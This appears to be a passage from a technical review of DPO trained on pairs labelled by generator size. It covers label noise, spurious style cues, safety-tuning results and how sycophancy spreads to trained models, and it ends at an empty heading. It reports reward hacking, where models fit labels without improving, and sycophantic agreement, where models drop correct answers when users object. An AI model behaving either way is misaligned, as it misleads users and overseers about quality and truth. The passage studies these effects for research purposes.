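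Constructed labels would be a harder test. Replacing $p$ with $1-p$ and $\varepsilon$ with $1-\varepsilon$ doesn't change $q$. So if the larger model's response is always the chosen one, it's impossible to tell from the labels alone whether that response really is better on a given prompt or every label for that prompt is wrong. FA-DPO gets additional information from the language model's own judgment early in training, before it has memorised many wrong labels. In one set of runs with 20 percent flips, accuracy was about 97 to 99 percent with this warm-up and 77 to 85 percent without it. If a whole class of prompts has reversed labels from the start, that early judgment may be wrong too.

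### Why two weak teachers can help a better student

The successful experiments with the size heuristic show that a model can improve despite many wrong labels. Geng and colleagues proved that this can happen in logistic regression, a much simpler setting where a model classifies each input as yes or no.

1. Each input is a point in a space with $d$ dimensions, drawn from a normal distribution that has the same spread in every direction. The right answer depends on which side of a flat boundary the point lies. A vector $\theta^*$ perpendicular to this boundary represents perfect knowledge.
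2. The student and the two teachers each have a vector of their own. The smaller its angle to $\theta^*$, the more accurate the model. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of these angles for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher.
3. Both teachers answer every input, and the better teacher's answer is the chosen one. If they agree, the student doesn't change. If they disagree, it moves towards the better teacher's answer, even when that answer is wrong.
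4. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction $v$, which is the better teacher's vector minus the worse teacher's, with both scaled to length 1. The part of $v$ that points along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. This is positive however bad the two teachers are, as long as one is better.

The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' mistakes and can lead the student astray. Training helps at first if

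$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle u_0, u_v\rangle$$

where $u_0$ and $u_v$ are what remains of the student's vector (scaled to length 1) and of $v$ after removing the part along $\theta^*$. The left side is the useful signal. It grows with the difference between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. The right side is the spurious term, which is large if the teachers' mistakes push the student further in the direction of its own mistakes.

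High dimension helps because two unrelated directions are then almost perpendicular, which makes $\langle u_0, u_v\rangle$ close to zero. In an example from Geng and colleagues, the student is right 80 percent of the time and the teachers 70 and 60 percent, which gives a useful signal of 0.096. If the teachers' mistakes are random, the spurious term is typically about 0.2 in ten dimensions but 0.013 in 2,000. Geng and colleagues calculate that above 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 percent of such pairs of teachers improve the student.

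The student in this example improves even though the labels are poor. In a high-dimensional space, about 27 percent of the pairs would have the right label, 17 percent would be reversed and 56 percent would be ties, from which the student learns nothing. Nearly two in five of the remaining pairs would therefore be reversed.

The student doesn't improve much, though. With a spurious term of zero, moving along $v$ raises its accuracy to about 80.2 percent at best. If training continues past that point, accuracy falls toward 57 percent, below that of both teachers, because $v$ eventually outweighs what the student started with. So the theorem guarantees an improvement only for a suitable length of training.

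### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem's most important limitation for constructed labels is that it assumes a student with a single flat boundary. The worse teacher is right on some inputs, but the student can't learn a separate preference for them, so the errors average out against the rest. A language model can tell a jailbreak from a maths problem and learn a different preference on each, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover errors clustered in one type of input.

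The theorem also assumes that the teachers' mistakes are unrelated to the student's. Language models learn from much of the same text and may share misconceptions, which would make the spurious term larger than it is for random directions. Ties have no effect in the theorem, but two written answers of equal quality can still differ systematically in style.

The loss is also simpler than DPO's. The size of an update doesn't depend on the student's current predictions, so the theorem doesn't capture how DPO makes its largest updates on labels that contradict the model. It also doesn't explain why gains level off as the gap between the teachers grows, or why training on pairs that ranked Qwen 2.5 72B above the 32B model made the student worse. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that language models are more complicated than this setting. The theorem is best read as showing that frequent label errors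 don't necessarily prevent learning.

### When reversing the answers does no harm

Lee, Zhou and colleagues paired right and wrong maths solutions from one 4B model. Training on these pairs improved the student even when the dataset always ranked the wrong answer above the right one. If the student had learned from the final answers, every label in that dataset would have been wrong, and training on it should have made the student worse.

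All four datasets drew on the same set of about 3,500 problems. On mathematics, ranking right solutions above wrong ones raised the score most, and ranking one wrong solution above another raised it least. The table gives the scores on science and other technical questions, which the pairs didn't cover.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Score on technical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 57.26% |
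| Wrong | Wrong | 57.09% |
| Right | Right | 56.72% |
| Wrong | Right | 56.63% |

The result differed by half a point depending on whether the rejected answer was wrong, and by about a tenth of a point depending on whether the chosen answer was right. Both differences are too small to draw conclusions from.

Lee and colleagues' explanation is that the reasoning matters more than the answer. To support this, they used pairs of responses from a 32B and a 3B model and had another model rate them for qualities such as whether each step follows from the last. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gap in one of these qualities worked about as well as training on all 16,500. On this view, a label that prefers the response with the worse answer can still correctly identify the better reasoning.

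That may be true of pairs from two different models, but it doesn't easily explain the reversed dataset. At the start of DPO, reversing every label in a dataset exactly reverses the update. If the right-over-wrong and wrong-over-right datasets contained the same solutions, their first updates pointed in opposite directions, and a small step couldn't have improved the model in both runs. The gain in both must then have come from effects that build up later in training, differences in the solutions selected, or chance in the tests. A run with random labels on the same pairs would help separate these explanations. Without one, the experiment is weak evidence that wrong labels are harmless.

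### Does the quality of the chosen response matter more?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, asked what DPO learns if nobody assumes that the labels reflect quality. Let $\pi_c$ be the distribution of chosen responses and $\pi_r$ that of rejected ones, and suppose the two are drawn independently. The model that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

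This describes constructed labels particularly well, because $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ are the two generators. Suppose the larger model answers the egg question with "six minutes" 60 percent of the time and "ten minutes" 20 percent of the time, while the smaller model gives those answers 30 and 40 percent of the time. The ratios are 2 and ½. With $\beta$ at 1, DPO doubles the weight of "six minutes" and halves that of "ten minutes". With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factors are 1,024 and 1/1,024. If the two models' percentages were swapped, so that the smaller model usually got the time right, DPO would favour the wrong answer, "ten minutes", just as strongly.

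Pan, Cai and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. To test this, they took five responses to each prompt, ranked them from best to worst with a reward model, and trained the same 8B starting model that Geng and colleagues used. The table shows their results with prompts from UltraFeedback.

| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
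| No preference training | – | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 |

Improving the chosen response raised the AlpacaEval score by up to 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one moved it by at most 2.9. A better chosen response also widens the gap between the two responses, so the researchers tested the two effects separately. Improving the chosen response while holding the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap while holding the chosen response constant added only 0.8 to 1.4.

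This result only partly conflicts with the delta learning hypothesis. Training with the second-worst response ranked above the worst still doubled the AlpacaEval score, so poor chosen responses were useful. The quality of the chosen response also mattered much less on GSM8K, where every trained model in the table scored between 78.6 and 80.8. Geng and colleagues averaged over 11 benchmarks, which gives less weight to the one where that quality mattered most.

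The evidence conflicts on whether the source of the chosen responses sets a ceiling on the trained model. Geng and colleagues used chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 3B, which scores 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2, and their trained model reached 36.1, practically the same as the best result in the table. They had over six times as many prompts, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that a model can score well above the source of its chosen responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues also prove that DPO can't raise the probability of a good response that is missing from the data, but their proof applies to a model that treats every response separately. A neural network generalises from one response to another. The model that went from preferring three bold sections to writing 81 is an example.

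The two groups also varied the gap in different ways. Pan, Cai and colleagues ranked the responses to each prompt by their reward model's scores, so by those scores every label was right, however wide the gap was. With constructed labels, a wider average gap between the generators usually also means fewer reversed pairs and ties. The small benefit of 0.8 to 1.4 points therefore doesn't include any gain from the more accurate labels that a weaker second generator produces.

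## Which irrelevant cues give the label away?

A shortcut can mislead a model even if every label is right. When all the pairs come from the same two generators, a difference in style is consistent across the dataset, so collecting more pairs doesn't remove it. Curci and colleagues trained a small language model on judged pairs from many generators, and its average score rose by 4.80 points. Training on pairs from two fixed generators lowered it by 0.14. Irrelevant cues are a plausible cause, but the researchers didn't test this directly.

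### How well one feature predicts the label

Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen generator's responses that have some feature, such as a numbered list, and $p_r$ the share of the rejected generator's. If the generators write independently, somebody who guesses the label from this feature alone, tossing a coin when the two responses match, is right with probability

$$\text{Acc}_f = p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big]$$

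The first term covers the pairs in which only the chosen response has a list, and the bracket covers the coin tosses. When the brackets are multiplied out, the terms in $p_c p_r$ cancel and leave $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$. If the rejected generator writes more lists, the guesser can pick the response without one, so the general result is

$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

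Suppose the chosen response always comes from the larger model, which writes a list in 90 percent of its responses, and the rejected one from the smaller model, which does so in 20 percent. In 72 percent of pairs only the chosen response has a list, in 2 percent only the rejected one does, and in the other 26 percent both or neither do. Picking the response with a list, and picking at random when both or neither have one, identifies the chosen response in 85 percent of pairs (72 plus half of 26).

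Curci and colleagues assume that whether the chosen response has the feature is independent of whether the rejected one does, but the result holds without that assumption. The share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature, minus the share in which only the rejected one does, always equals $p_c - p_r$. This is useful because two generators tend to write lists for the same prompts, which violates independence.

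The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula. Adding more pairs weakens a coincidental pattern, but not one caused by a difference in how the two generators usually write. With ten times as many prompts, the presence of a list still predicts 85 percent of the labels, and a model is trained on ten times as much evidence that lists are good.

The cue can also be much stronger within one subject than in the whole dataset. Suppose a tenth of the prompts are mathematics problems, on which the larger model boxes 95 percent of its final answers and the smaller model boxes 15 percent. Neither model uses boxes elsewhere, so the rates over the whole dataset are 9.5 and 1.5 percent. The box then predicts 90 percent of labels on mathematics but only 54 percent over the whole dataset.

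Several weak cues can also predict the label well together. For example, ten unrelated features might each appear in 60 percent of chosen responses and 40 percent of rejected ones. Each feature alone then predicts 60 percent of the labels, but picking the response with more of the ten is right about 81 percent of the time.

### What training does with the cue

*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) analyses DPO in a simplified model that scores a response by adding up weighted features. The preference depends on some of these, the core features, and the rest are spurious. The loss depends only on the total score, so training can lower the loss through either group.

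At the start of DPO, the model and the reference are identical, so every pair has the same influence. In the simplified model, the average first update to a feature's weight is therefore proportional to $p_c - p_r$, the same difference that appears in the accuracy formula. If the larger model is correct 80 percent of the time and the smaller one 60 percent, the difference for correctness is 0.2. The difference for lists is 0.7, so the first update strengthens the preference for lists three and a half times as much as the preference for correct answers.

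Balancing the averages doesn't completely solve this. According to *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), Moya and colleagues showed that a spurious feature with an average difference of zero can still gain weight through its correlation with a core feature across pairs.

The result from Pan, Cai and colleagues in the previous section shows where training ends up if it runs to the minimum of the loss. Suppose the two generators differ only in how often they write lists. DPO multiplies the odds of a list by

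$$\left(\frac{0.9/0.2}{0.1/0.8}\right)^{1/\beta} = 36^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 1, a model that used lists in half of its answers would use them in 97 percent, which is more often than the larger model does. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it would use them practically always.

### Length and formatting in real pairs

Curci and colleagues started from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which a model judge had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts, had two models from one family write new responses, and marked the larger model's response as chosen. They repeated this with five pairs of generators. The table shows how often the chosen response was longer and how much training on each dataset changed the average benchmark score, in points. The four chat models (Qwen2 1.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen1.5 4B and Mistral 7B) were scored on seven benchmarks and OLMo 2 1B on four, so the last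 two columns aren't directly comparable.

| Preference data | Chosen response longer | Median difference in characters | Change, four chat models | Change, OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged, many generators | 55% | 64 | +2.5 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 | +0.5 | −0.9 |
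| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 | +1.0 | −0.4 |

In the Qwen3 and Gemma data, always picking the longer response would match more than 80% of the labels. The OLMo 2 data has almost no length cue, but training on it still helped much less than training on judged data. For OLMo 2 1B, the datasets without a length cue were among the worst. So length alone can't be the main explanation. The loss also divides each response's score by its length, which should weaken this shortcut.

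The researchers then recorded 11 formatting features of responses to GSM8K's maths problems, including boxed answers, bold text, bullet points and a row of hash signs before the answer. Using only these features, a simple classifier separated chosen responses from rejected ones with an AUROC of 83 percent on one dataset and 100 percent on another. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly picked chosen response higher than a randomly picked rejected one, so 50 percent is guessing and 100 percent is perfect separation.

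One of these datasets came from an OLMo 2 pair with little difference in length, and the researchers chose the other to show how extreme the problem can get. Both results cover only maths problems, where answers have recognisable formats. The 100 percent figure is therefore an example of what can happen and may not be typical.

Some of these features may also be signs of quality. Curci and colleagues argue that if a prompt required a certain marker, both responses would contain it, so it wouldn't help tell them apart. But a weak model may leave out a required marker. The chosen response is then better partly because it has the marker, and a model should learn to include it.

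### Recognising the generator

Removing the obvious cues may not hide which model wrote a response, because models differ in many small habits. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a text. It was right 97.1 percent of the time with five leading chatbots, where guessing would give 20 percent, and 96.3 percent of the time with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different families. Asking those four models for at most 100 words in one paragraph lowered accuracy only to 93.0 percent, and asking for plain text without formatting lowered it to 91.4 percent. Shuffling the words of each response also made little difference, so word choice carries much of the information.

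Models from the same family are harder to tell apart, which matters for the size heuristic. When a classifier had to distinguish two sizes of Qwen 2.5 from single responses, its accuracy ranged from 63.1 percent (14B and 32B) to 85.5 percent (14B and 72B). The task is easier with a preference pair, which always contains one response from each model. If the classifier's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, comparing the two responses would raise accuracy from 63.1 percent to about 68 percent, and from 85.5 percent to about 93 percent.

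Two responses from the same model are much more alike than responses from different models. When the researchers sampled responses from one Llama model in different ways, the classifier had to choose between two sampling methods and was right at most 59.6 percent of the time. A judge who ranks two samples from one model may still favour longer or better formatted responses, but the model's identity can't reveal the label.

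Irrelevant cues can also predict people's judgments when the two responses in a pair come from different generators. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma et al., 2026) examined a dataset in which people read two descriptions of the emotions in a video clip and picked the more accurate one. Seven models wrote the descriptions, and each pair came from two different models. A simple classifier given only the descriptions' lengths and the names of the models that wrote them predicted people's choices with a score of 65.8. A trained model with 7 billion parameters that also received the video and audio scored 66.8. Guessing scores about 50.

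The trained models could have reached the same score by watching the video, so this doesn't prove that they used the generator's identity. The researchers therefore looked at 552 pairs in which people had preferred the description from the model that usually lost. On these, the trained models picked the usual winner's description 63 to 80 percent of the time. The usual winner may write better descriptions on average, but the trained models evidently gave too little weight to the individual clip.

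In that dataset, a rule that always picks the generator that usually wins matches people's choices on about two-thirds of pairs. With the size heuristic and two fixed generators, the same rule would match every label, because one generator always wins. A model that recognises the generator could then predict every label without using the content.

### Did the cues cause the poor results?

Curci and colleagues also trained six chat models, the four in the table plus Qwen1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B, on pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B. Judged data raised the average score of all six. The fixed pair raised the scores of three and lowered those of the other three, by up to 3.0 points. Mistral was a small exception to the general pattern, gaining 0.8 points from the Gemma pair and only 0.5 from judged data.

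During training, the models learned the labels from fixed pairs very well. They gave the chosen response the higher implicit score about 27 percentage points more often than with judged data, but their benchmark scores hardly moved. The researchers interpret this as reward hacking, in which a model gets better at the training objective without getting better at the task.

That is a reasonable interpretation but not the only one. It assumes the difference in quality was the same in both kinds of data, but the responses came from different models. The quality gap between Qwen3 32B and 0.6B is very wide, so their pairs should be easy to rank even for a model that judges only quality. That would explain the accurate rankings, though not why benchmark scores didn't improve.

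The chosen responses may also be better in the judged data. Pan, Cai and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response mattered most in their experiments, so this could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because taking the chosen responses from the much stronger Qwen3 32B instead of Qwen3 4B had almost no effect.

Showing that the cues were responsible would require changing only the cues. Curci and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it impractical on a large, varied dataset, where nobody can list all the relevant features in advance. Instead, they tested the explanation indirectly by using more generators.

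### A larger pool of generators

If the chosen and rejected responses come from many models, a feature that one model overuses may appear in either one, so $p_c - p_r$ shrinks. It reaches zero only if the feature is unrelated to quality among those models. For example, if better models generally write longer answers, length still predicts the label no matter how many models contribute.

Size is a poor way to compare models from different families, so the researchers ranked nine models by their scores on IFEval, GSM8K and MBPP, a programming test. They divided the models into three tiers of three. For each prompt, they drew two tiers and one model from each, and marked the response from the higher tier as chosen. A separate dataset mixed seven of the generators from the earlier experiments. The table gives the change in average score, in points.

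| Model in training | Single pairs (average of five) | Seven earlier generators mixed | Nine generators in tiers | Judged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The nine generators did better than single pairs for three of the four models, but that setup also used new models and a new way of ranking them. Most of the gain came on IFEval, where Qwen1.5 4B improved by 9.1 points while its mathematics and programming scores fell. IFEval was also one of the tests used for the ranking, and the top tier scored 71 to 77 percent on it while the bottom tier scored 16 to 47, so the pairs may simply have contained a wide gap in instruction following.

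Mixing the seven earlier generators is a cleaner test of diversity, because most of the models stayed the same. It improved three of the four models by 0.24 to 0.39 points. This supports the explanation, but the effect is much smaller than the gap to judged data.

The tiers also leave much of the problem unsolved. A top-tier response is always chosen and a bottom-tier response is always rejected. If top-tier responses contain lists more often than bottom-tier ones, about two-thirds of that difference remains between the chosen and rejected responses. A model that could identify both generators could still predict every label.

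### Why Geng and colleagues found the opposite

Geng and colleagues found that pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B worked as well as judged data for training Tülu 3's 8B starting model. When they repeated the experiment on the SFT version of OLMo 2 7B, its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the pairs and to 54.8 with judged data.

The choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the disagreement. Both groups tested an OLMo 2 model on instruction following, truthfulness and two kinds of mathematics. On those four tests, Geng and colleagues' 7B model gained about 6 points on average from size-labelled pairs, while Curci and colleagues' 1B model lost 0.14 points.

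The generators may explain some of it. Qwen 2.5 3B is only twice the size of the 1.5B model, and the two may write more alike than Qwen3 4B and 0.6B do. The chosen responses from the Qwen 2.5 pair were also slightly shorter on average, so training on them couldn't reward the model just for writing more. But the OLMo 3 developers used Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, a pair that produced almost no gain for Curci and colleagues, and the OLMo 3 7B Instruct model gained 5.7 points. The developers did limit the difference in length on chat prompts.

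Differences between the models being trained seem a better explanation. The successful experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that had been through SFT and had a lot to gain from preference training. Curci and colleagues' models of that size gained only 0.5 to 1.8 points, even from judged data. OLMo 2 1B had much more to gain, but it is small, and a small model may learn formatting more easily than better reasoning. This is a guess, since neither group varied model size while keeping the pairs fixed.

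The prompts probably mattered less. Both groups used prompts from the Tülu and OLMo projects, although the OLMo 2 1B set is mainly instruction following, mathematics and programming, where formatting cues are common.

Training settings also differed. Geng and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the amount of data and the random seed, and trained their models for between about 3,000 and 8,000 small updates. Curci and colleagues used 1,000 larger updates. They found that a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ often damaged models trained on fixed pairs, so they also tried much lower rates. Both groups used low learning rates, but with only 1,000 updates, some of Curci and colleagues' models may have barely changed.

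Training OLMo 2 1B on the Qwen 2.5 pairs and Tülu's 8B model on the Qwen3 4B and 0.6B pairs would narrow this down.

Two models in a family can also differ in more than size. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) tested pairs from ZeroSearch, a family of models trained to answer questions using simulated search results. Qwen3 8B's score on MuSiQue, a question-answering test, fell by 1.3 points after training to prefer the 7B model's responses over the 3B model's. The proposed explanation is that different models simulated the search results used to train the 7B and 3B versions, so the two learned to cope with different difficulties.

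### Safety training with a stronger model's answers

The largest differences appear in safety training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with DPO on 10,000 safety-related prompts and varied where the responses came from. They then gave each model 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers that got the worst rating, so lower is better.

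| Chosen response | Rejected response | Average of six models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 53.8 | 30–66 |
| A larger open model's | The model's own | 54.8 | 33–69 |
| The one people chose in the original data | The model's own | 56.5 | 31–69 |
| The one people chose in the original data | The one people rejected | 25.7 | 4–41 |
| Best of 11 models' responses | Worst of 11 models' responses | 22.2 | 4–39 |
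| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 14.3 | 1–29 |

The datasets in the first three rows have constructed labels, and models trained on them gave fully harmful answers more than half the time on average. In the last two rows, a reward model picked the best and worst responses. The table doesn't include results for the models before preference training, so it doesn't show that the constructed pairs made them less safe.

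General benchmarks alone would not have revealed the problem. With 10,000 general prompts, the same ways of making pairs gave nearly equal average scores on tests of knowledge and common sense.

When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, a linear classifier could separate them from the rejected ones almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within the first few steps. When the model being trained wrote both responses, the classifier's scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped, and the loss fell slowly. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the model trained on GPT-4o's responses learned to recognise superficial differences in style and did not need to learn what makes an answer safe. They also found that the safest models came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate, since pairs that are too similar may contain little information about safety.

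Mixing generators seems to be only a small part of the problem. In the last two rows of the table, which use the same labelling method, going from 11 generators to one lowered the share of harmful answers by 8 points. Letting a reward model choose among 11 generators, instead of always preferring GPT-4o's answer to the model's own, lowered it by 32 points.

Wrong labels may also have contributed. All six models had been through SFT that included 50,000 safety examples, so they probably already refused some harmful requests. If a model and GPT-4o both refuse, the pair is close to a tie, but training still lowers the probability of the model's own refusal. A reward model that compares the two responses would be less likely to include such a pair. The experiment can't distinguish this effect from a shortcut, because the datasets that were easiest to separate were also the ones with constructed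 labels.

The researchers tried to remove three possible cues from the pairs that ranked the people's choice above the model's own response. For the model in this test, the share of harmful answers was 51 percent before any changes, 49 percent after they matched the average lengths, 60 percent after they removed formatting debris, and 53 percent after they kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 test requests, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so none of these changes had a clear effect. One would expect this if many cues reveal the generator and each change removes only one.

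### The first few words

Some cues appear as soon as a response begins. Given only the first token, the classifier of Sun, Yin and colleagues picked the right model out of four or five about half the time. ChatGPT often opened with "Certainly!" or "Sure!", while Claude more often began by referring to the text it had received. *UNMASK* (2026) reports similar patterns in preference data. When a response to a maths problem contained the phrase "let me help you solve", it was the chosen one 86 percent of the time.

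Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, measured how much the beginning of a response reveals about the label. They trained reward models on only the first part of each response in three preference datasets. The table gives the models' accuracy on RewardBench, in percent.

| Part of each response kept | Skywork | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.9 | 73.9 | 66.0 |
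| First 50% | 75.9 | 73.3 | 72.2 |
| First 40% | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.7 |
| First 33% | 70.0 | 70.2 | 62.4 |
| First 25% | 69.9 | 63.6 | 55.6 |

Removing half of every response barely reduced overall accuracy, and on RLHFlow it improved accuracy. Some categories changed much more. With half of each Skywork response, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7 to 73.2 percent, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4 to 77.7 percent. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, reward models trained on only the first tenth of each response still identified the chosen one about 70 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for whole responses.

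An early signal can be a real sign of quality rather than a shortcut. In an example from Qi and colleagues, the prompt asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, and each response answers in its first sentence, so a reader can choose correctly without reading further. The experiment shows where the information is, but not whether it concerns quality.

Qi and colleagues compared a DPO-trained model with its reference token by token and found that the two differed most at the start of a response, which suggests that DPO will act most strongly there. If the larger generator tends to open with "Certainly!", a model can learn that word long before it learns to answer better. The RLCD model similarly learned to begin most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry". None of the three datasets in the table comes from two fixed generators, so the opening could reveal even more about the label in pairs that do.

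On reasoning problems, the signal can appear much later in the response. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked a variant of DPO during training. Early in training, the difference in score between chosen and rejected responses was concentrated in the middle and later parts of the text. By the end of training, it was concentrated in the final part, where the answer is. The signal's position also depends on how the pair was made. If a developer inserts an error into a good response and leaves the rest alone, both versions are identical up to the error, so their opening words can't reveal the label.

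## Can the pairs pass on traits that nobody labelled?

Two generators can differ in visible ways, such as using numbered lists or opening with "Certainly!", and in ways that no single pair reveals, and training can pass on both kinds of difference. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found an example of the second kind in OLMo 3. Preference training more than doubled how often the 7B Instruct model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, although the pairs contain no clear example of this behaviour. The pairs labelled by model size caused most of the increase.

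### Measuring how easily a model gives in

Blank and colleagues call this behaviour sycophantic agreement. In their test, a model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, the user objects, and the model answers again. The 11 objections range from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." Some of them cite a textbook or an expert, but none suggests another answer. The rate of sycophantic agreement is the share of second answers that are wrong, averaged over the 11 objections.

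The researchers used 1,000 questions that all 49 models in the study had answered correctly the first time. Only 1,032 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions met this condition, so most of the 1,000 are easy.

| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | Gave up a correct answer |
|---|---|
| After SFT | 12.5% |
| After DPO on all the pairs | 31.6% |
| After the final stage, reinforcement learning | 33.0% |
| After DPO on the judged pairs only | 21.1% |
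| After DPO on the size-labelled pairs only | 38.1% |

The paper's text gives 35 percent for the last figure, while its full results give 38.1. After DPO on all the pairs, the rate ranged from zero to 92 percent across the 11 objections. It had risen for ten of them and stayed at zero for the other.

Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that name a particular wrong option. The model already gave in to these 97.5 percent of the time before DPO, and 96.7 percent of the time afterwards. DPO made it give in to vaguer objections too, most of which it had resisted before.

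A second experiment shows that the prompts weren't responsible. Tülu 3 8B gave up 11.4 percent of its correct answers after SFT and 7.0 percent after DPO on its usual judged pairs. When the researchers repeated the DPO stage with the same prompts, but with chosen responses written by Qwen3 32B and rejected ones by Qwen3 0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0 percent.

### The generators' own rates

Qwen3 32B, which generated the chosen responses, drops 13.6 percent of its correct answers on this test, while Qwen3 0.6B drops only 0.6 percent. But the trained model drops 38.1 percent, nearly three times the rate of Qwen3 32B, so it can't simply have copied that model.

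To see what determines the result, Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models on the same prompts, using other pairs of generators from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. They predicted each trained model's rate from

$$\ln\frac{s_c}{s_r}$$

where $s_c$ is the chosen generator's own rate of sycophantic agreement and $s_r$ is the rejected generator's. This one number accounted for 76 percent of the variation between the trained models ($R^2 = 0.76$). The table gives some of the results, in percent.

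| Chosen generator | Rejected generator | Chosen generator's rate | Rejected generator's rate | Trained model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 13.6 | 0.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 0.6B | 5.3 | 0.6 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B | 44.9 | 24.2 | 22.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 32B | 46.4 | 27.1 | 17.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | 27.1 | 46.4 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 4B | 5.3 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
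| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 32B | 0.6 | 13.6 | 0.6 |

How often the trained model gives in depends on the rejected generator as well as the chosen one. Llama 3.1 8B gives in far more often than Qwen3 14B, but preferring Llama's responses led to a lower rate because the rejected generator also gave in often. When the researchers reversed the labels of the original pair (last row), the trained model almost never gave in.

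The fit depends heavily on Qwen3 0.6B, whose rate is so close to zero that any ratio involving it is extreme. Without the six pairs that include this model, the published rates for the other ten pairs give an $R^2$ of only about 0.2.

Model size could explain part of the pattern, because the larger Qwen3 and Llama models usually give in more often. Two pairs of generators help to separate the explanations, but their results conflict. Qwen3 14B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3 4B, but ranking the 14B model's responses higher roughly doubled the rate at which the trained model gave in. This suggests that the trained model picked up something else that comes with size. With OLMo 2, the smaller model gives in more often, and ranking its responses higher led to the higher rate, as the log-ratio predicts.

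The judged half of the OLMo 3 data also fits the line. Its responses came from many models, so Blank and colleagues averaged the models' rates, weighting each model by how many of the chosen or rejected responses it had written. They suggest that a judge often picks larger models' responses because those responses are better, and that larger models also tend to be more sycophantic. A large pool of models makes it less likely that one very sycophantic model will write most of the chosen responses.

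### Why DPO follows the difference

Pan, Cai and colleagues showed that DPO multiplies the probability of a response by a power of $\pi_c/\pi_r$, the ratio of the probabilities that the chosen and rejected generators give it. A behaviour that is rare in the chosen generator can therefore become common in the trained model if it is much rarer in the rejected one. SFT on the chosen responses involves no such ratio, so it moves the model towards the chosen generator's habits regardless of what the rejected generator does.

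Blank and colleagues tested this by training the SFT model on only the chosen responses from the full dataset. The rate rose to 21.3 percent, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other training methods that use both responses raised it to between 32 and 45 percent, so the problem isn't specific to DPO.

This explanation still has a gap, because the ratio in the formula concerns responses to the dataset's prompts, which hardly ever include a user objecting to a correct answer. Blank and colleagues replace it with the ratio of the two generators' rates of sycophantic agreement. The correlation across their 15 models somewhat supports this approximation, but the formula doesn't imply it. The student must somehow generalise from ordinary answers to how it handles an objection.

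### Looking for the pairs responsible

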